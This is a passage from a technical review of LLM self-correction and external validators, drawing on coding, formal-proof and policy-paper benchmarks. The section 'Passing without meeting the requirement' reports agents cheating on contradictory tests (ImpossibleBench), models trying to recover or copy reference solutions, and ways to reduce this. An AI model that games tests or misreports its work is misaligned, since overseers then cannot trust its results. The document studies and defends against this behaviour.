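| The same with alternatives, as JSON | 36 | 29 |

The alternatives account for nearly all of the improvement. The format barely changed the number of games won, although the models needed slightly fewer attempts with JSON.

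The second message added almost no new information, because the original message already gave the number of the failed command and every retry included the rejected plan. The results therefore don't show that an error's location is useless. The list of alternatives did add information, because it revealed what was in the room. In a game that takes two steps to win, the list must often have included the winning command.

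More attempts didn't make up for a poor error message. In a subset of 15 games, Qwen won four with the original message whether it had four attempts or eight, and Llama won two. With the alternatives, Llama won nine games with four attempts and 11 with six. Ray and Goyal had the models choose their most likely response each time, which encourages repetition and may partly explain why extra attempts didn't help with the original message. When they allowed some randomness, Qwen still won more than twice as many games with the alternatives as without them, but that test didn't vary the number of attempts.

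### When the rule is private

A game can list every valid command, but a company's rule may accept only one answer, which the model has no way of knowing. *Self-Reflective APIs* (Canedo, 2026) tested this case with an API, an interface through which programs send requests to a service. The service converted recipes and enforced its own rules, such as requiring a particular brand of flour in recipes for people with coeliac disease.

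When a request broke a rule, the service returned a generic error, a plain-English diagnosis, or the diagnosis with a machine-readable fix. Each model attempted ten tasks three times with each kind of message and could retry up to five times.

| Tasks completed | Generic error | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 60% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 47% | 87% |
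| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 50% | 63% |

How much the fix helped depended on whether the model could work it out from the diagnosis. The models succeeded in one of nine attempts when the diagnosis said that a specific certified brand was required, and in all nine when the message also named the brand. But for a meringue recipe that wrongly contained baking powder, the diagnosis alone was enough every time. In one task about scaling quantities, the models did slightly better without the fix, partly because they sometimes applied the new amount to the wrong ingredient when given it.

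The experiment doesn't support Canedo's conclusion that structure beats verbosity, because the third message differed from the second in content as well as format. In an earlier version of the experiment, the plain-English messages accidentally included the fixes and did about as well as the structured ones. Together with the TextWorld results, this suggests that the content made the difference.

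The gains for the two Claude models are large, though somewhat less certain than the reported p-values imply, because the 30 attempts in each group were repeats of ten tasks. The improvement from the fix was not significant for GPT-4o mini. In a second test using a billing service, all three models completed every task when the message contained the fix and about half when it contained only the diagnosis. The researchers wrote both the rules and the fixes, so a perfect score mostly shows that the models could copy an answer into a request.

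### When the validator returns only a score

Some validators can measure progress even though they can't identify a fix. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 60 tasks in which they had to find an input that would make a program run a particular branch of its code. In one version the agents had only the source code, and in the other they could also test an input and receive a score for how close it came to reaching the branch.

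The score raised the average success rate of seven models from 19.3% to 36.4%, and every model improved. GLM-5.1 rose from 1.7% to 23.3%, but the strongest model, Qwen3.8-Max, rose only from 50% to 55%. Agents reached the right function more often, and when they did, they were more likely to meet the condition that guarded the branch.

This comparison doesn't isolate the value of a detailed score, because the agents with feedback could also tell when they had succeeded and keep trying until then. A plain pass or fail result would have been enough for that. The agents without feedback sometimes stopped at a near miss without knowing it.

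Even with the score, failure to meet the final condition accounted for 163 of the 267 unsuccessful runs. The score showed that an agent had reached the right function but not which part of the condition remained unmet. Shi and colleagues haven't tested their suggestion that feedback should identify that part, though it fits the TextWorld and recipe results.

### Why detail hardly mattered in 2024

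Stechly and colleagues found that, outside Blocksworld, GPT-4 did about as well when a sound validator reported only that its answer was wrong as when the validator listed the errors. This seems to conflict with the 2026 studies, but unlike the models in those studies, GPT-4 never received a list of valid alternatives. Kambhampati and colleagues had proposed "constructive" critics that would suggest changes to a plan, but the GPT-4 experiments didn't include one. In TextWorld, too, a message that identified the error without offering alternatives barely helped.

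GPT-4's original prompt also contained everything it needed to solve the problem. If it gave two connected points in a graph the same colour, the validator reported an error that GPT-4 could have found itself. Asking again gave GPT-4 another chance to find a valid colouring, which the validator could then confirm. But when a model lacks a fact that it is very unlikely to guess, such as the name of an approved flour brand, a rejection that doesn't supply the fact leads to repeated failures, and the loop can only escalate.

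This explanation fits the results, but no single experiment has tested it. A validator's message can also help without adding a new fact. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 already had all the rules, yet it did much better when the validator named the first impossible action. This was probably because it no longer had to find the error itself, which it was bad at.

For a house rule, then, the validator should return whatever the model is unlikely to know or work out. The message "replicas > 5 requires cpu_limit >= 1.0" states the rule, but the model could satisfy it by cutting replicas from eight to five, and the validator would accept the result even if the user had asked for eight. A better message would be "cpu_limit is 0.5; with the 8 replicas requested, it must be between 1.0 and 8". It gives the current value and the permitted range, and makes clear which number should change.

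## How do external validators fail?

A sound validator guarantees only the constraints encoded in it. The loop can still fail silently if the validator omits a rule or implements it incorrectly, if the agent finds a way to pass without meeting the requirement, or if the check never runs.

### A rule that nobody wrote

Suppose the agent in the deployment example corrects its file for the eight checkout replicas. The file now satisfies the schema and both house rules, so the harness deploys it.

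Each replica opens 20 connections to the company's database, which allows 100 in total. Checkout used to run four replicas, which needed only 80, so nobody had written a rule about the limit. Eight replicas need 160. The first five take all 100 connections, and the other three can't reach the database. Their health checks still pass, because `/health` shows only that the program is running. If the platform divides requests evenly, three in eight now fail.

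Both validators worked correctly. Once somebody has diagnosed the fault, the missing rule is easy to write:

```python
def check_connections(config, pool_size, db_limit):
    needed = config["replicas"] * pool_size
    if needed > db_limit:
        return [f"{needed} connections needed, database allows {db_limit}"]
    return []
```

But of these values, the configuration file contains only the number of replicas. `pool_size`, the number of connections each replica opens, comes from the service's settings, and `db_limit` comes from the database's. A critic that read only the file couldn't have spotted the problem either. The harness has to look up both values every time, because a copied value becomes wrong when somebody changes the original.

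### Wrong patches that passed

Coding benchmarks give a good idea of how much wrong work gets past a validator, because researchers can recheck the accepted patches with stronger tests. SWE-bench Verified normally runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that those files may not cover everything a patch affects.

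That study ran all the available developer tests on 877 patches from three systems that had passed the benchmark, and found that 68 (7.8%) were wrong. It then generated inputs to compare each patch with the official fix, and 260 patches behaved differently in a suspicious way. The researchers inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 such studies, warns that whether a sample's results can be projected onto all the patches depends on how the sample was drawn. As a rough calculation, between 15% and 31% of the accepted patches were wrong, depending on how many of the uncertain ones were.

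*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes what is probably the best remedy for such gaps. It adds tests for code that a fix affects but the existing tests never run. It then generates plausible but wrong patches that the existing tests accept, and writes new tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches, about 20%. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), all 30 leading systems it examined changed rank.

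Some of the rejected patches may have been correct, because a new test can require an incidental detail of the official fix. Before the main comparison, *SWE-ABS* found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and revised or removed them.

SWE-bench Pro also has weak tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an agent-assisted review found tests that would pass an incomplete fix in 4.1% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, while human engineers found them in 9.4%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but that figure mostly reflects other faults, such as tests that are too strict.

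Even good tests check only how code behaves. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but wasn't ready to use, because it lacked tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written. A team that cares about these problems needs separate checks for them.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

A validator can also enforce the wrong rule. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the agent has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the task description, so a correct solution with a different function name fails.

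OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of 138 audited tasks had faulty tests or descriptions. OpenAI picked tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty tasks alone are 16% of the full 500. Most of these faults cause tests to reject correct work. This failure is visible unless the agent changes the work to pass the test.

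Formal proof shows the problem most clearly because its checking is so reliable. Lean, a widely used proof checker, has a small core, called the kernel, that checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement. The kernel can't check whether that statement means the same as the original problem. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can silently change meaning.

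*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an error in the formal version of Problem 124, from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of it.

Automatic checkers run over 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks found 398 defects that a machine could certify. This count isn't an error rate, because the versions overlap and half of the defects were assumptions stated without proof in a single benchmark. Some wrong statements also cause visible failures. In a test of 20 flawed statements that were impossible to prove, two models solved none. Once the statements were corrected, one model solved three and the other solved two.

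The same gap appears in program verification. Dafny is a programming language whose verifier can prove that code meets conditions written alongside it. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny solutions to HumanEval problems, using an earlier group's prompts. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the solutions, but only 1.9% of those accepted had a condition that referred to a separate specification, and 94.7% had no condition on the result. For these programs, the verifier proved little more than that they were well formed and would finish. Most of the code was still correct, since 92.6% of the solutions passed the benchmark's tests, but the verification provided little evidence of that.

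A verifier can accept a wrong program even when it requires a specification. In one system, every verified component has to refer to a specification, yet 11% of verified solutions to one set of Rust problems and 15% to another failed hidden tests. This can happen when the specification is too weak. For example, if a program should return the largest number in a list but the specification requires only that the result isn't negative, a program that returns 0 for 5, 3 and 7 passes. Some of the failures may instead come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests.

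The best remedy is to test the rule on cases with known answers. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), concrete examples exposed every defective specification in a set of 110 Dafny programs, including some in programs that had passed verification. For the health-check rule, a team could run the validator on one file with the timeout equal to the interval and another with the timeout one second shorter. If someone had typed `>` instead of `>=`, the validator would give the wrong result on the first file. This test takes minutes, but it doesn't help if the person who chose the examples also misunderstood the rule.

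Asking a model to review the rule is less reliable. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for errors in formal statements, it caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistics, describes three false statements that survived several rounds of model review. The agent kept leaving their proofs unfinished and proposing larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples. If an agent repeatedly fails a check, the rule may be at fault. A surprisingly easy pass can also be a sign of a faulty rule, and the audit prompt in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) encourages the model to look for such passes.

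### Passing without meeting the requirement

When an agent revises its work until a check passes, passing becomes weaker evidence that the work is correct. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first patches passed model-written tests, but 50 of those failed the benchmark's withheld tests. After revision against the same model-written tests, 251 patches passed them, but 64 of those failed the withheld tests. Revision therefore raised the number of accepted patches by 22 and the number of wrong patches among them by 14. For GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 13.

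This could have happened without the agents exploiting the tests. The patches that needed another attempt probably belonged to harder tasks, as in Stroebl and colleagues' experiments.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured deliberate exploitation more directly. They altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written task. In one version they changed a single expected result, and in another they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told agents to prioritize the written task over the tests. An agent that follows this instruction scores zero, so every pass counts as cheating.

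GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one changed result. No agent could pass these tasks honestly, so the rates don't show how often agents cheat on ordinary work. However, an agent in a real project faces much the same situation when a test is faulty.

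These models are from 2025, and the newer figures measure something slightly different, namely how often models try to recover the reference solution to a benchmark task. According to a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), two Claude Opus models tried this in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the runs examined, Gemini models rarely, and GPT models not at all. The summary gives no denominators, and an attempt isn't necessarily a success. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the problem was serious enough for the testing company Artificial Analysis to drop SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions.

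In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance but prevented only some of the cheating. Letting an agent stop and ask for human help worked better for some models. With conflicting tests on SWE-bench, it cut the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with only a small loss in performance on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. A harness should therefore let the agent ask for help and also prevent it from editing its tests, since neither measure is enough for every model.

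### A check that never ran

A harness can wrongly treat a missing result as a pass. The `run_loop` function in the previous section accepts the output whenever the list of errors is empty, even if a validator timed out and returned an empty list or the caller supplied no validators. Some published tools do the same by design. When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code, and 0 conventionally means success. *Exit codes*, the documentation for check-image, a tool that inspects packaged software, lists 0 as the code for a run in which the user skipped every check.

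A harness can also lose the result of a check that did run. In *The agent said it ran the checks*, Sarajčić (2026) recommends a Stop hook, a command that runs automatically when an agent tries to finish and sends it back to work if the checks fail. But he found that OpenAI's Codex could report a completed turn and exit with code 0 even after the hook had used up its permitted attempts. A program that looked only at the exit code would treat the work as successful. The hook's record had the correct result, so the harness should read that instead.

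Even established validators have had faults. Wu and colleagues report that correcting the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs changed the verdicts on 79 patches in the Verified set. In Lean versions before 4.20, a bug let one command report success without the normal kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three published proofs by an AI model that depended on the bug.

The best remedy is to make "could not check" a separate verdict. Zafar (2026), in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*, describes a code-review tool that reports known problems first, then any check that didn't finish, and gives a clean result only if neither exists. The same order works for a self-correction loop:

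```python
def decide(required, verdicts):
    found = [verdicts.get(name, "could not check") for name in required]
    if "failed" in found:
        return "revise"
    if not found or "could not check" in found:
        return "escalate"
    return "accept"
```

Here `required` lists the checks that must run, and `verdicts` holds the results returned. A check with no result counts as "could not check", and if the list of required checks is empty, the harness sends the case to a person instead of passing it. This creates more work for people, so the harness should rerun a check after a temporary fault before escalating.

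Zafar also applies the third verdict to searches that find nothing. If a search finds no code that calls a function, the function may still be in use, because programs can call functions in ways the search doesn't recognise. The tool therefore reports that it couldn't establish whether the function is in use.

### Telling agents how to test

Luu's *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (September 2026) tested whether naming a good technique in the prompt helps developers avoid weak tests. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had to implement Zstd, a data-compression format, in the language Rust. Luu compared 26 prompts, including one with no advice on testing, and four "skills", which are longer instruction files that an agent can open. Luu ran each option 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at a much higher setting, then ranked the 30 options mainly by how many runs passed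 every hidden test.

| Rank out of 30 | What the agents had to use |
|---|---|
| 1 | A short testing skill that Luu wrote |
| 2 and 3 | Property-based testing, by name and through the Proptest library |
| 4 and 5 | ACL2 and Kani, two formal verification tools |
| 6 | The instruction "Make no mistakes" |
| 7 and 8 | An audit with random testing of risky areas, and an audit alone |
| 9 | No advice |
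| 24 | Test-driven development |
| 26 | The proof checker Lean 4 |
| 28 | Differential testing |
| 29 and 30 | Alloy and Verus, two formal verification tools |

Most of the advice therefore led to worse results than giving no advice. Agents told to "make no mistakes", an instruction that began as a joke, behaved just like the ones given no advice. Luu had correctly predicted that test-driven development, writing tests before the code, would do poorly. Lean's low rank and the success of Luu's own skill were surprises.

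The agents' work shows why the techniques helped so little. Differential testing compares two implementations on the same inputs, but no agent built two complete ones, and when they duplicated parts, both versions often had the same bug. Agents with Verus mostly proved facts unrelated to likely bugs, and some of the proofs only restated their assumptions. When Luu told agents to use Rust's built-in test framework, they wrote twice as many tests at medium effort, but their code was no more correct.

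Many tests used inputs that couldn't reveal the fault. One feature of Zstd splits data into four streams, and agents often tested it with four identical streams, which would hide any mix-up in their order. They also tested bit order with sequences that read the same in both directions. Luu's skill told agents to choose asymmetric examples, but at least one agent that had identified the bit order as risky still tested it with a palindrome.

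Luu warns that the exact order doesn't mean much. With 160 runs, the standard error of a pass rate can be as high as four percentage points, and the top prompt out of 30 probably had some luck. The result for property-based testing, which checks a general rule on many generated inputs, is a little more convincing. Every agent told to use the technique chose Proptest, so Luu in effect ran the same condition twice, and it did well both times.

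The experiment covered only one model and mainly one task, although 40 runs of each prompt on an email protocol gave similar results. The agents also rarely applied the techniques properly, so the experiment doesn't show that the techniques are ineffective. In Luu's experience, agents can add useful tests once a person has set up a sensible structure for them.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves uncovered |
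|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | A second set of tests, and less feedback for the agent | Requirements missing from both sets |
| Checks written independently of the solution | Skilled work for each kind of task | Misreadings that the check's author shares |
| Comparison with a trusted implementation | A reference, and people to judge the differences | Faults in the reference, and inputs nobody tried |
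| Several partial validators | More false rejections | Rules that none of them contains |
| "Could not check" as a verdict | More cases for people to handle | Checks that run but test the wrong thing |

A held-out test stays independent only if the agent doesn't revise its work in response to the result. The harness should run these tests once, after the loop has accepted the output, and send any failure to a person. If the harness returned the error to the agent, the agent might fix the fault, but the team would then need a new test to check the fix.

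The evidence for checks that people write independently is promising. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as a set of 113 coding tasks, each with a hand-written program that checks behaviour rather than a particular implementation. Datacurve, which made DeepSWE, compared it with SWE-bench Pro on 30 tasks from each, using a language model to judge the patches. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time and rejected correct work 24% of the time, while DeepSWE's rates were 0.3% and 1.1%. However, Datacurve was assessing its own product, and model judges also make mistakes.

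Giving the check to a separate agent is cheaper but less certain to help. In Luu's experiment, 42 of the 160 agents told to audit their code had an independent agent do it, and those runs did worse than the rest. Agents may have asked for help mainly when the work was already going badly, so this doesn't show that using an independent agent made the results worse.

A trusted implementation is most useful when the new program should behave exactly like an old one. Zafar describes a study that graded faster versions of existing GPU code by comparing both versions on fresh random inputs. The agent can't prepare for particular inputs, and nobody has to work out the expected results by hand. The method would also suit refactors, where the old code is the reference, but a new feature usually has no reference.

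People still have to judge the differences, and the reference isn't always right. In an older set of Java patches that Wu and colleagues discuss, generated tests disagreed with 16 patches that researchers had labelled correct. Ten of these patches turned out to be wrong, and the disagreements over the other six were false alarms.

Partial validators work well together when they catch different faults. In the study of 877 accepted patches, the developer tests caught 68 and the comparison with the official fix flagged 260, but only 45 patches were in both groups. But the harness shouldn't automatically reject every patch the comparison flags, because most of the flagged patches that people inspected remained uncertain.

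False rejections also accumulate, as they do with repeated critic calls. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues cite, 47.8% of the patches that remained after filtering with generated tests were correct, but the filter had discarded 80% of the correct patches. A loop can recover from a false rejection only if the model can produce another correct output. In a different experiment, a check for crashes and memory errors rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches, but adding it to a repair system helped the system correctly fix only one more bug.

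## When does self-correction help without an external validator?

For some tasks, nobody can write a validator. A program can count the words in an email to an angry customer, but it can't tell whether the email will calm the customer down. Self-correction produced its largest early gains on such tasks. Training has since made models much better at finding mistakes in some tasks that do have right and wrong answers.

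### Self-Refine's results by task

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, tested their loop on seven tasks. With GPT-4 as the model, the scores were:

| Task | What the score measures | First answer | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue reply | Preference in a direct comparison | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | Preference in a direct comparison | 3.8 | 36.2 |
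| Inventing an acronym | Preference in a direct comparison | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code readable | Variables with suitable names | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Writing with up to 30 given concepts | Coverage of the concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | Programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The dialogue scores are shares of the same comparisons, so they add up to 100, and two equally good replies would each score 50. The revised reply won about three comparisons in four. This is a clear win, but it doesn't mean the share of good replies tripled, and it shouldn't be averaged with gains in accuracy.

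People compared some of the pairs without knowing which answer was which, and GPT-4 also acted as a judge. Its preferences correlated with people's at 68% to 82%, depending on the task. When GPT-4 judges revisions based on its own feedback, it may favor the features that feedback called for, as the judge in Pan and colleagues' essay experiment seems to have done.

Math performance hardly improved because the model seldom detected its mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. It had solved 74.8% of them on the first attempt, so even if every answer it flagged was wrong, it missed at least three quarters of its wrong answers. When an outside source indicated whether an answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five percentage points.

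Specific feedback helped more than a general request to improve. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 when it rewrote the text without any. The differences were much smaller for code optimisation, where the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 respectively.

The reported gains are probably overstated, though. The rerun with fuller instructions showed this for the task of writing with given concepts, and the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* raises a similar objection to the mathematics, coding and dialogue tests. Some of the prompts for the first answer had unsuitable instructions or wrongly labelled examples, while the prompts for feedback and revision were sound. The loop was therefore partly correcting errors caused by the researchers' own first prompts.

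### Answers that come apart

The same survey, which covers research up to May 2024, found no convincing case on general tasks in which prompting alone let a model improve on the best first answer it could have given with the same information. It did find exceptions, mainly tasks whose answers break into parts that the model can check separately.

Suppose a user asks for politicians born in New York. The model writes a list of names, and Chain-of-Verification then has it generate and answer a question about each person's birthplace. Each question is easier than the original because it concerns one person. If the answer for one person is "Chicago", the model can remove just that name.

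This doesn't help with omissions, because checking the names on the list can't reveal a missing one. How the harness divides the work also matters. A critic of the deployment configuration should check one house rule at a time, because checking one field at a time would miss both rules.

The survey also predicts that self-correction will work well on puzzles such as Game of 24, where checking an answer takes one short calculation. But in Stechly and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's self-critique lowered its score on that puzzle from 5% to 3%. An easy check helps only if the model performs it reliably and acts on the result.

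The survey's other condition is fine-tuning, or further training on examples. With enough examples of good feedback, models learned to correct themselves on many tasks. However, many of the studies used more than 100,000 examples, written by people or by a stronger model. One system learned from 178,000 pieces of feedback from ChatGPT. A company with a new rule about health checks will have far fewer examples.

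### Measuring the generation-verification gap

Both conditions make checking easier relative to producing an answer. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, put a number on that advantage. A model *f* produces many answers to a question, and a verifier *g* scores them. *J*(*f*) is the average quality of the answers, or simply their accuracy if each is right or wrong. The scores determine how much weight each answer gets in a new average, and the generation-verification gap is the improvement:

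gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*(*û*)]) − *J*(*f*)

Here *û* is the verifier's score, *w* turns a score into a weight, and *f*[*w*(*û*)] is the reweighted mix of answers. If *w* is 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the rest, the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. In self-correction, *f* and *g* are the same model.

In the earlier example of a model that is right 60% of the time, 73% of the answers its critic accepts are correct, so the gap is 13 percentage points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room for improvement. Here the relative gap is 13 out of a possible 40 points, or about a third.

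A positive gap shows that the check is worth something, but not that its approval is safe to rely on.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question and had the same model check each answer once. They used base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

One of their tasks was four-by-four Sudoku. Solving a puzzle can require trying several possibilities, whereas checking a solution only means confirming that each row, column and block contains every number once. Qwen2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles. Its gap was 17.0 points, so accuracy nearly tripled to 25.8% among the answers it favoured, though about three quarters of those were still wrong.

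The three smaller Qwen2 models had almost no gap on Sudoku, although the puzzle is equally easy to check whatever the model's size. Song and colleagues suggest that these models had probably seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but little checked Sudoku. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. If it is right, an unfamiliar house rule could cause the same difficulty.

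Trivia is the opposite case, because checking an answer requires the same fact as producing it. A model that doesn't know who wrote a song can't tell whether its guess is right by rereading it. Qwen2 72B answered 41.5% of the trivia questions correctly, but its gap was below one percentage point, as was the gap for every other size of Qwen2.

Task-specific constraints can resemble either case. A critic can easily compare a timeout with an interval once the prompt states the rule, but a critic that hasn't been given the approved brand of flour can't check the flour in a recipe any better than the model that wrote it.

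A better model doesn't necessarily have a larger gap. Song and colleagues found that stronger verifiers increased the gap when the generator was fixed. When the verifier was fixed, stronger generators reduced the gap because their remaining mistakes were harder to detect. Models also tended to score their own answers generously. On a scale from 1 to 10, every model's most common score was 10.

Combining different checking methods helped a little. Qwen2 72B's gap was at most 2.5 points with any one of three methods, such as labelling an answer correct or giving it a score with reasons. Accepting only answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.7 points. The methods' results were only weakly correlated, which makes combining them more useful than calling one critic repeatedly.

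Song and colleagues also trained models on answers the models themselves had approved, then repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models became more likely to give a correct answer in one or a few attempts, but less likely to find one in many attempts, possibly because they had failed to recognise some correct but unusual answers and the training then made those answers rarer.

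### Teaching a model to revise

Training a model on answers it has approved can only reinforce judgements it already makes. Google DeepMind's SCoRe (2024) instead trained a model to make better corrections. The model attempted a problem, received a standard prompt to look for errors, and tried again. During training, a program compared both attempts with the known answer. After training, the model corrected its answers using only its own judgement.

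Plain fine-tuning had barely worked. It trains a model to imitate cases in which an earlier version of it gave a wrong answer and then a right one, but the trained model makes different mistakes from the ones in those cases. Imitation also encouraged the model to give its best answer first and then change almost nothing.

SCoRe used two stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts:

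1. The training rewarded a correct second attempt while keeping the first attempts close to those of the original model. The model therefore couldn't earn the reward just by improving its first answer.
2. The training then rewarded both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

Before the training, reviewing its work lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on the MATH problems from 52.6% to 41.4%. After the training, 60.0% of its first attempts and 64.4% of its second attempts were correct. Out of 1,000 problems, the second attempt would correct 58 wrong answers and make 14 correct answers wrong.

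This is self-correction, and it reverses the damage that review had done. But 342 of the 400 wrong first answers would still be wrong after review. The model also learned from problems with known answers, so the external check took place during training. A team could train a model on a house rule in the same way only if it could already score the model's attempts.

### Proofs and the verifier's verifier

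A mathematical proof can reach the right conclusion by a faulty argument, so comparing final answers isn't enough to check it. DeepSeek therefore trained a language model to judge the argument itself (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025).

A verifier rewarded only for giving the right grade could correctly mark a proof as faulty while objecting to a sound step. In a self-correction loop, a revision based on that objection can damage the sound step and leave the real error in place. DeepSeek added meta-verification, which checks whether the faults the verifier reports are real, and this greatly reduced the number of invented faults.

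DeepSeek then rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and repairing faults before it submitted a proof. As the proofs improved, they became harder to judge, so DeepSeek spent more computation on checking and used the results to label new proofs. It then trained a better verifier on those labels without more human grading. The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam mathematics competition, using a lot of computation for each problem.

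Other researchers made substantial progress without training. In 2025, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built a pipeline in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a proof, tried to improve it, and then checked it under a separate prompt. In this check, the model listed the proof's faults and separated errors from steps that lacked justification. It could review that list before revising the proof. The pipeline accepted a proof only after it passed the check five times, and abandoned the attempt if serious faults persisted for ten rounds.

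A pipeline in which a model criticised and revised its own answers solved five of the six problems from one International Mathematical Olympiad. Choosing the best of 32 separate attempts by the same model earned only about 32% of the marks. This is some of the best evidence that a model can do more by criticising and revising its work than by trying again, although the comparison doesn't separate the critic's effect from that of the rest of the pipeline.

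Olympiad problems suit self-correction without an external validator because the problem states every condition, the standard for a valid proof is the same for everyone, and the model has seen many proofs and corrections in training. A customer's booking has few of these advantages, because the policy may be ambiguous and the result depends on records outside the conversation.

Results that rely on a formal proof checker are a different case. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This shows that Claude can produce valid proofs, but not how often it would have recognised an invalid one without the checker.

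### The 99% recall figure for policy papers

A large recent improvement in checking comes from economics. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, needed a way to review 1,000 papers that their project had generated with AI, each evaluating a policy such as a tax or a subsidy. They wrote a codebook, CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), that classifies the errors such papers might contain, and built a benchmark to measure how many of those errors a model could detect.

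Recall is the share of errors that the verifier finds. Over about eighteen months, it rose from around 30% with early reasoning models to about 83% with the best models by February 2026, and then to 99% with Codex 5.6 Sol in July. The lowest price for reaching 50% recall also fell roughly 90-fold in a year.

This is strong evidence that GPT-4's failures are not a permanent limit. But the 99% applies to papers with a single planted error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall fell when a paper contained several errors, and the verifiers' confidence was still a poor guide to which papers needed a human reviewer.

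The verifiers also did not revise the papers they examined. In a self-correction loop, the critic may share the misunderstanding that produced the error, and each revision may be written to answer the critic's last objection, but the benchmark measures neither effect.

Recall also doesn't account for false alarms. A verifier that rejected every paper would have 100% recall, and *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) points out that a critic can reach any level of recall by blocking more work. Precision, the share of reported errors that are real, does account for false alarms. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott assessed precision with an expert's help, but on the findings of an earlier model, Codex 5.5 high, so there is no precision figure to match the 99% recall.

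*To Err Is Human* (2025) gives some idea of how precise an AI checker can be. Experts reviewed 316 possible mistakes that its system had flagged in published AI papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. That system looked for objective mistakes in formulas, calculations, figures and tables, so its precision can't be used as an estimate of CRED's.

The Economist, quoted in Cowen's *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (2026), reports that the verifier flagged errors in all 1,000 papers and at least one severe error in 842. The papers may well be that bad, but a verifier that raises a few false alarms per paper would also flag errors in nearly all of them.

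Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested systems on ten papers with 100 planted errors, and all the systems struggled to find omissions. In a similar University of Chicago study of papers from eight fields, the best set-up found 71.6% of the planted errors. Nobody yet knows how well these results apply to mistakes that researchers make themselves.

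Alexis Akira Toda tested several models on four published papers in economic theory, each containing an error he had helped identify or correct. According to his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. ChatGPT Pro did best, and sometimes constructed counterexamples and corrected proofs. Four papers are too few to estimate an error rate, and checking a theorem differs from checking a policy evaluation. Still, a verifier with 99% recall on planted errors could do far worse on errors that the author and the journal's reviewers missed.

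### Do the gains reach house rules?

Errors in proofs and policy papers mostly violate standards that a whole field shares. None of these tests measures how often a model catches a violation of a single company's own rule. The closest evidence comes from critics that review particular projects or can inspect the system an agent is working in.

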